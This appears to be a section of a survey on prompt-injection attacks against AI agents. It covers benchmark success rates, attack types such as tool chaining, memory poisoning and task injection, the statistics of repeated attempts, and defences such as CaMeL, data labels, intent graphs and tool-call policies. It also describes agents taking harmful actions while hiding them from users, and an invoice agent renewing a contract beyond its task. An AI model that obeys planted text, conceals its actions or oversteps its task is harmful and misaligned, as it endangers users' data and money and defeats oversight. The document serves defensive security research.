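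Chained attacks on eight agents succeeded on average 80.0% of the time after one try and 91.2% after three. Rates for individual agents ranged from 77.8% for Magistral Small to 95.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. All eight models are now old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

The chains also contributed less than the headline figure suggests. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while asking for only the last step, with no earlier conversation, succeeded 72.8% of the time. Part of the difference may come from the full attack's extra tries. When Li and colleagues tested real MCP servers and let the attacker see only the tools' descriptions, the full method succeeded in 35.5% of tasks, compared with 12.5% for an attacker who improvised. There were only 32 tasks, so these rates amount to about 11 successes and four.

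*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) tests attacks from both malicious users and hostile content, which makes the difference between them easier to see. The benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. An attacking model adapts over many turns to what the agent does. An evaluator judges success by comparing the agent's actions with a known sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

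The user is the attacker in two of the five types of attack. In intent hijacking, the user gradually persuades the agent to do something harmful, and in tool chaining the user divides the harmful task into harmless-looking calls. The other three types work through content that the agent reads. Objective drifting shifts the agent's priorities, task injection adds a task to the user's own, and memory poisoning plants false notes for later. These are the success rates:

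| Model | Intent hijacking (user) | Tool chaining (user) | Objective drifting (content) | Task injection (content) | Memory poisoning (content) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
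| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out an injected task, but a malicious user could get it to complete 73.3% of the tool chains. Jiang and colleagues think its safeguards recognise a harmful request but not the same request split into harmless calls. Its average over all five types is 28.9%, a figure that would mislead both the shop and the person with the email assistant. (The paper also gives GPT-5.1 an average of 69.9%, but the five rates in its row average 60.2%.)

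Spreading an injection over several pieces of content made some models much more likely to follow it. GPT-5.1 followed 2.1% of injected tasks when the attacker planted one message, and 21.5% when the attacker planted several and adjusted them along the way. Claude stayed at 0%, and Gemini 3 Flash rose only from 41.0% to 43.1%. For the longer attack, the attacker must control several things the agent will read and be able to watch how it responds, and someone who sends a single email usually can't do either.

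### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which people, rather than a language model as in *AgentLAB*, wrote the attacks for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, which were doing office tasks with tools, writing code or operating a computer through its screen. The users in these scenarios were honest, and the participant controlled one part of something the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file.

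An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates depend on whether unsubmitted attempts are counted. Participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

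The rule about hiding the attack also lowers the figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official success rate. A harmful payment or deletion does damage even if the agent mentions it afterwards, so for many threat models 16% would be the more relevant number.

Only 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but after about 12,000 attempts, participants had found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attack succeeded in every scenario.

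Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would often have to guess. But the rates are averages over attempts by people of very different skill, so an expert could do better. *AgentLAB*'s result for GPT-5.1 also suggests that text planted in several places can succeed where one message fails.

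### The entry point matters as much as the model

LivePI tests a real installation of OpenClaw with working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Each of its 169 cases combines an entry point, a way of presenting the planted text and a harmful goal, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox or turning off the firewall. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.3 to judge the results. For goals with a visible effect, they also checked for the effect itself, such as a sent email or a wallet transaction.

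| Entry point (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository links (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial posts (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

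The overall success rates depend heavily on how many test cases each entry point has. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 times (10.7%), and 15 of those came through group chats, where OpenClaw gives strangers' messages the same role as the user's. Without the group chats, the rate would be 3 out of 154, or about 2%, so the 10.7% figure doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't read them. For a user of that model, changing how OpenClaw labels group chat messages might help more than switching to a better model.

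The four repository cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the near-uniform failures are a good reason to restrict what an agent may install. Zhao and colleagues also note that they have not yet measured how much the results vary between repeated runs.

### One step or the whole chain

*LivePI* counts an attack as successful only when the attacker's goal is achieved. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, May 2026) shows why this check is important. It examines what happens when someone asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that an attacker wrote. The attacker controlled only the page and had to guess roughly what the user would ask.

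The researchers first measured whether text on the page could make the chatbot carry out the attacker's objective instead of just summarising. A new technique succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%), and an older one in 4 of 136 (3%). The model and the type of attack were the same for both techniques, so testing only the older one would have made the chatbot look very safe.

They then demonstrated a complete chain that ended with the chatbot sending private information to the attacker. The evidence was an entry in their own server's log containing an invented person's birthday. They give no success rate for the chain, and they ran it on a different version of ChatGPT from the one in the first experiment.

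The 72% therefore applies to the injection step, not to the leak. The success rate for a whole chain is the rate for the first step multiplied by the rate for each later step, given that the earlier ones worked. If the later steps together worked half the time after a successful injection (a made-up figure), the chain would succeed in 36% of attempts. Yang and colleagues note that the later steps include getting past the model's safety rules, and that better ways of doing this would raise the overall rate. They tested only in Korean and found that small changes in tone could affect the result.

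### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Several of these studies also tested defences. In *AgentLAB*, a classifier that screened retrieved text for instructions cut the success rate of task injection against GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. It worked less well against memory poisoning, where the success rate fell from 63.3% to 31.6%.

Zhao and colleagues got an even better result by combining a filter on incoming text with a program that checks each tool call before it runs. With both in place, no attack in LivePI achieved its goal against GPT-5.3-Codex. On ordinary work, the program stopped or sent for human review only nine of 899 tool calls. However, the researchers had written seven of the rules specifically for the resources in their test, and they say they are not claiming general protection.

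*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences that looked nearly perfect against a fixed set of attacks could fail once attackers adapted to them. An attack success rate of 0% on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows how it works.

In *STAC*, a safety instruction that told GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits reduced the attacker's first-try success rate from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third try the rate was back up to 86.7%. Adapting doesn't always help, though. When Li and colleagues gave the attacking model the exact wording of the defences they tested and told it to get round them, its success rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. It dropped the harmless-looking conversation that had been working and turned to more obvious tricks. A tester who saw only that result might conclude that the defences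 were strong, when the attacker had adapted badly.

### The leading models of autumn 2026

Resistance to indirect injection has improved. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document describing the model's tests and risks, OpenAI reported that the model was significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. These statements compare each company's models with its own earlier ones, so a buyer can't use them to judge which company's model is safer.

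The attack success rate in Gray Swan's general test fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the improvement in the browser may be larger. According to VentureBeat, professional testers had a success rate of about 31% against Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments before the product's safeguards took effect. Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all of its 129 browser scenarios. If the Opus 5 result includes safeguards, some of the improvement came from the software around the model.

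Google's models have also become more resistant to attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets. In practice, nobody can draw such a sample, because attackers choose the situations. The premise of Meta's Rule of Two, that models cannot yet reliably detect and refuse injections, is therefore weaker than it was in 2025 but still reasonable.

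These rates also go out of date within months. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the model's November system card. A team choosing a model should check the newest card instead of relying on figures for Opus 5. Resistance to injection also does not imply resistance to malicious users, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's results in *AgentLAB* showed.

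### When attempts are cheap

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. It also gives the measured rates for ten and 100 attempts, so we can check the formula:

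| Attempts | Formula with p = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, so the attempts can't all have been independent and equally likely to succeed. This is probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks worked 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never worked in the rest. The average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but the rate would be about 34% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. These rates are close to the measured ones, although other explanations could fit too.

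The formula is a useful warning in a threat model, but it doesn't predict risk well. An agent that fails 4.7% of the time may never fail in some situations, and one attempt per day for 100 days isn't the same as 100 attempts by someone who learns from each. In the public competition, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, and participants were not running out of ideas, even against the stronger models.

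Anyone with an account can also practise privately on their own copy of a commercial agent and send the victim only an attack that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The chance that such an attack succeeds against the victim is therefore perhaps 50%, rather than 0.5%. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on other models, succeeding against each between 44% and 81% of the time.

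An attacker can also get more attempts by sending one message to many people. If an email reaches 1,000 agents and each has a 4.7% chance of obeying it, the attack will succeed about 47 times on average. That average is the same even if the agents' responses are linked, so that they might all obey or all resist together.

Defenders can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. Anyone can send an assistant a hundred emails, but a shared document may be open only to colleagues. An alert after the first blocked attempt can end a series of attempts early, though it won't help much against an attacker who has already practised elsewhere. If an action is irreversible, such as a large payment, even a low attack success rate is a good reason to require a separate check on it.

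### Applying a test result to another agent

The injection success rate for Opus 4.8 varies widely by setting. Besides the browser rate of about 31%, VentureBeat reports that in coding an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. A team that relied on a single rate for the model could be wrong by a factor of ten.

A model's settings can also affect how often attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues turned off reasoning in most models to make the comparison fair to models without it. When they reran attacks against Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it. This result covers only one family of models, but it suggests that the competition's rates may not apply to agents that run with reasoning on.

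Success rates also depend on which cases are tested. The 79.2% average for KnotScryer's skill chains covers only chains that had already passed several filters. A model may be more or less likely to pursue a benchmark's harmful goals than the ones a real attacker would choose. In the public competition, the harmful action was always related to the agent's task, such as marking an important email as read. An agent might be more likely to refuse an unrelated action, such as turning off a firewall.

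These tests measure only the share of attacks that succeed. To estimate how many incidents to expect in a year, a team also needs the number of attacks it is likely to face, and then it has to consider the damage from each incident. A payment agent that few strangers can reach may be at less risk than an email assistant, even if attacks on the email assistant succeed much less often.

A team can get more relevant figures by testing its own agent, with its real tools, permissions and guards, on the paths that a flow graph or code analysis has found. The measured success rate will still depend on the testers' skill. Comparing rates before and after a change is more reliable, provided the testers can adapt their attacks to the change. Such a comparison might show that limiting an agent's email recipients prevents a leak even in runs where the model obeys the planted text.

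## Updating the threat model while the agent runs

A threat model describes an agent as it was when somebody analysed it. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) lists some ordinary changes that make that description wrong: adding a tool, rewriting the system prompt, adding a third-party plugin or turning on a new kind of memory. Any of these could complete an attack path that the analysts had ruled out.

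Tools can also change without the team changing them. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) points out that MCP lets a server change a tool's definition after a user has approved it. Acharya and Gupta propose that the software compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the definition, when the user approves the tool and again before every call. If the hashes differ, the earlier review no longer applies. This check takes almost no computation, but it covers only the definition, and a server could change what its code does without changing the definition.

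Even if nobody changes anything, the agent's memory grows, and its path through its tools depends on what it reads. A model made at design time can list possible paths but can't show which one the agent is taking. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) distinguish assessing a threat from enforcing a decision. An assessment might find that a workflow risks tool misuse, whereas enforcement has to allow or refuse a particular call. They argue that software must repeat this decision throughout a task, because each step can change what the agent may remember, how much of its budget remains and what a person has approved. Agent Scan's guard already checks calls before they run, and researchers have proposed several kinds of rule for such checks.

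### Labels that stay with the data

Toxic flow analysis labels tools, whereas information-flow control, a much older technique, labels data and carries the labels along as a program uses it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

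Before a tool call runs, a program outside the model checks the labels against a policy. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, is allowed only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are also trusted. A call that sends data out is allowed if the agent decided on it in a trusted context or if every recipient has permission to read the data. A user can therefore have the agent send a private document to someone new, but planted text can't.

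Labels like these can record what a tool's description can't, such as whether an employee or a stranger wrote a particular Jira ticket. Someone still has to set up the system to label each ticket correctly.

The main difficulty is that the language model reads everything in one context. After the agent opens one email from a stranger, its whole context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks every later payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this partly as a question of how finely to label the content. Software can label each message separately, but the language model may still combine them all.

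### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, designed CaMeL in 2025 to avoid this difficulty by keeping untrusted content away from the model that plans. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

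1. A "privileged" model, which sees the request but not the email, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable, along with a record of where it came from.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The address inherits the email's label.
4. The interpreter checks the policy for sending mail. If the address belongs to a known, trusted contact, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

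Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program exists before any model reads them. They could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but not the labels, was open to this attack. The check in step 4 deals with it.

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which testers plant instructions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model running under CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks, even with no policies switched on. Separating the plan from the data was enough to stop the attacks, so these tests barely measure what the policies add.

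Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and similar systems reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because the model has to write longer programs.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on 112 industrial tasks, with each agent under CaMeL but without any policies. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

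The same study found that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent doesn't hold for a team of agents. In one test, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. Text planted in the database became part of that request. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model interpreted the planted text as an instruction, and the agent also emailed the details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees.

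In 949 attacked runs per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the two channels. But nearly all the successes were against two older models. Without CaMeL, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. For a team using a model this resistant, these results show CaMeL's drawbacks much more clearly than its benefit, which would have to come from stopping attackers who adapt.

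Even careful tracking can miss a flow of information. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if a bank balance is above some amount. CaMeL labels the variable as secret if the change happens. Otherwise the variable stays public, although its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built a system without this gap and proved its guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies.

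### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the model can plan in advance. When an agent must act on what it reads, Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model read a variable's contents, but then treats the model's context as untrusted. *SPA* (2026) applies planning and labels to agents that persist between requests, where an old note could otherwise be trusted as much as a new instruction.

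Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the drawbacks of labels because it compares a labelled agent that gets no human help with an ordinary agent that can, in effect, get unlimited approvals. They counted how many approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8.

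The study's own agent, Prudentia, is given the policies and can ask the user to endorse a piece of content. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The study assumed that a person would catch every harmful request, but a user who endorses the email without noticing an eleventh job planted by an attacker approves that job too.

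### Allowed and forbidden sequences

Another kind of rule looks at the order of calls. Acharya and Gupta's framework includes a composition policy, which assigns one of three values to each ordered pair of tools:

ρ(tᵢ, tⱼ) ∈ {allow, deny, audit}

Each entry in the table determines whether the agent may call tool tⱼ after tool tᵢ in the same run. For example, a team could block the agent from sending email after reading a file but allow the reverse order. Each rule is easy to read and quick to check, but the table grows with the square of the number of tools, so 20 tools make 400 ordered pairs and 700 tools make 490,000.

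A table of capability pairs can't express a danger that requires three capabilities together. Suppose an agent can fetch web pages, read private files and send email. It is reasonable for the agent to email someone web search results, email a private file to a colleague, or open a private file after reading a web page. A run that uses all three capabilities has the lethal trifecta. The table has no entry for "email after both a web page and a private file", so it can prevent that run only by denying at least one useful pair. Ordinary graphs can't express joint preconditions either.

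Other distinctions are missing too:

- The same pair of tools can send a lunch menu to a colleague or the payroll to a stranger.
- The policy doesn't record whether anything from the first call went into the second.
- It can forbid a second payment after a first, but it can't set a limit of five.
- It covers a single run, so it misses anything that passes to a later run through memory.

The word "after" also needs a definition. If it means "immediately after", one harmless call in between defeats the rule. If it means "at any later point", one early file access rules out email for the rest of the run.

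Acharya and Gupta call composition policies a first step. Their design adds data labels and a monitor that tracks a run and could record that the agent had read both a web page and a private file. They say their framework would cover 21 of the 23 kinds of attack they list, but they have not built or tested it, and the figure comes from matching defences to attacks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order of events.

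Tripathi and colleagues measured how well their system enforced its rules. When one agent hands work to another, the system carries restrictions forward, so an agent can't gain permissions by delegating, and the second agent inherits any need for approval. The system intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a policy, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. These results show how reliably the system enforces its own policies, but not whether those policies are the right ones.

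### Comparing each call with the task

A rule about tools applies to every task, but what is normal in one task may be suspicious in another. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) instead builds a small model of each task. Before the agent reads anything, a language model uses the user's request and the full list of tools to write an intent graph. The graph lists the goals, the tools each goal may use, any arguments the request determines and any necessary order. Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph in a few microseconds.

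In one example, the user asks for a summary and the email addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. Text planted in the event's description leads the agent to try to send an email, and the code blocks the call because sending email isn't in the graph.

The method assumes that the request and the list of tools are trustworthy and that the attacker controls only what the tools return. Planted text can't enlarge the graph, because the software builds the graph before the agent reads the text. A malicious tool description could influence the graph, so a team would still need something like the hash check. But the software makes a new graph from the current tools for each task, so the graph is never out of date.

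Shavit tested the method on recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These are the results for 76 tasks that had played no part in the design:

| What the code checks | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks with a flagged call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
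| Tools, arguments and order (full audit) | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The list of permitted tools provides most of the protection. Enforcing the order of steps adds little protection and nearly doubles the share of ordinary tasks in which a call is blocked. At least 15% of the ordinary tasks needed a tool that the graph had left out, and checking the calls more carefully would not fix that.

Shavit recovered some of the loss by exempting tools that only read the user's own data. When both tools and arguments were checked, the exemption cut the share of tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%, and the number of attacks that reached their harmful step did not rise. Exempting the tool that fetches web pages let more attacks through, because a web address can carry data out. A second language model, which reviewed flagged calls without seeing any tool results, released about a quarter of the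 remaining false alarms and none of the harmful calls.

These figures come from replaying old runs. The replay assumes that a blocked agent doesn't look for another route, which overstates security, and that a blocked task has failed, which overstates the number of tasks lost. AgentDojo's built-in filter, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts, let 6.5% of attacks succeed without reducing the number of completed tasks. Shavit doesn't claim to beat it. In a live trial with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the trial couldn't show whether the audit prevents attacks. Nobody has yet tested the audit against an attacker who knows how it works.

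### Influence is not authority

An intent graph also leaves a gap when the agent has to look something up. If a user asks the agent to pay Alice, the graph can permit a payment, but it can't contain an account number the user never gave. Planted text that changed the number might therefore get through. Some guardrails try to catch this by measuring how much outside content influenced a tool call.

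Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether such a measurement can separate legitimate work from an attack. When a user chooses to pay Alice and the bank's lookup tool supplies her account number, the number has to influence the payment, but the tool gains no authority over who gets the money. If planted text sends the money to Mallory instead, outside content has again influenced the payment, but without the user's authority.

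The researchers built 24 cases in which they kept the action, the value and the user's permission the same and changed only whether the value came from the user or a legitimate tool. Their score estimates how much each source supports the action by removing the sources one at a time. When the value came from the tool, all 24 cases scored as more like attacks, whether Llama or Gemma calculated the score. With the cut-off at zero, moving the value from the user to the tool changed the decision from allowing the action to flagging it in 20 cases for Llama and 18 for Gemma.

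The score does contain some information about attacks. On average, unauthorised actions scored 0.53 points worse on Llama's scale than authorised actions that used a value from a tool. But taking the value from a tool instead of the user shifted the score by more, 1.18 points. A cut-off that avoided every false alarm caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

Two complete guardrails also had trouble. One of them, AgentWatcher, uses a language model to judge the influential text. It flagged four of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but all 48 actions when the text conflicted with it. In a separate test, it reduced the attack success rate from 16% to 0%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%.

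AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside content had less control over it. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its final review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but 57.5% of those actions passed automatically and never reached it. It did better in a live test on 14 tasks, where unauthorised outcomes under conflicting text fell from 17 of 70 runs to 2.

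Ahad and colleagues built the 24 cases for this comparison, so the results don't show how often false alarms occur in real use. They also had to reconstruct the scoring method from a published description. Still, the results are good evidence against treating influence as proof of an attack. A flow graph has the same limitation, because it doesn't record what the user permitted. A guard has to get that information elsewhere, such as from the request, a list of approved payees or the user's answer to a question.

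### Re-running the analysis when something changes

Run-time checks depend on a correct description of the tools and policies, and that description needs updating too. Leath and Huang recommend repeating the threat analysis whenever a developer proposes a code change. Their tool, TITO, which Leath maintains, scans a repository for tools, data flows and memory, and sorts the threats by MAESTRO's layers. On a sample agent with five kinds of tool, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds.

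TITO can compare the proposed version with the current one and show only the threats that the change adds or alters. Developers would soon learn to ignore the full report if it were repeated each time. With the shorter report, someone who adds a tool sees what that tool makes possible, and the team can automatically block changes that introduce a critical threat. This answers Shostack's complaint about unmanageable findings fairly well, because the developer only has to think about one small change that they are already working on.

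Leath and Huang report that teams add more permission checks once they see these comparisons, but they give no figures and don't measure how many threats TITO misses. The tool mainly covers the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers, where the evidence is in the code. It also runs only when a developer proposes a change, so it doesn't scan when a user connects a new MCP server or a company updates one.

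### OpenAI's advice to companies

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, access to data or autonomy, or starts running in a different place. If an update lets a read-only connector write data, the new action should stay unavailable until the connector's owner has reviewed it. The company should also keep a register of approved capabilities, so that an agent can't start using a tool just because it has found one.

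In its guide, OpenAI suggests starting a threat model by analysing components separately, then tracing the path from untrusted content to a consequential effect. That path should include a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. OpenAI also asks teams to test capabilities both singly and in combination, such as access to sensitive data with a way to send it out, or a command shell with unrestricted network access.

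It also calls for the agent's "maximum completed effect", meaning the most serious thing it can do before someone or something else has to decide. If an agent reads customers' records and drafts replies, requiring approval for each reply limits what it can send that way, but the agent has still read the records and may have another way to disclose them.

Another example involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, so every component permits the payment. But renewing a contract was never part of the task, and under the guide a person should decide. An intent graph might catch this, but a check for untrusted content would not.

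OpenAI's guide advises placing limits as close as possible to where an action takes effect. A payment system should enforce its own maximum, and a code repository should block unsafe changes whatever the agent has read. The guide includes no measurements, but this approach helps when a threat model is out of date. The payment system's limit still works if the agent has acquired a tool that nobody analysed, as long as that tool can't make payments some other way. OpenAI also prefers permissions that expire, so that an exception made for one task doesn't become part of the agent's normal access.
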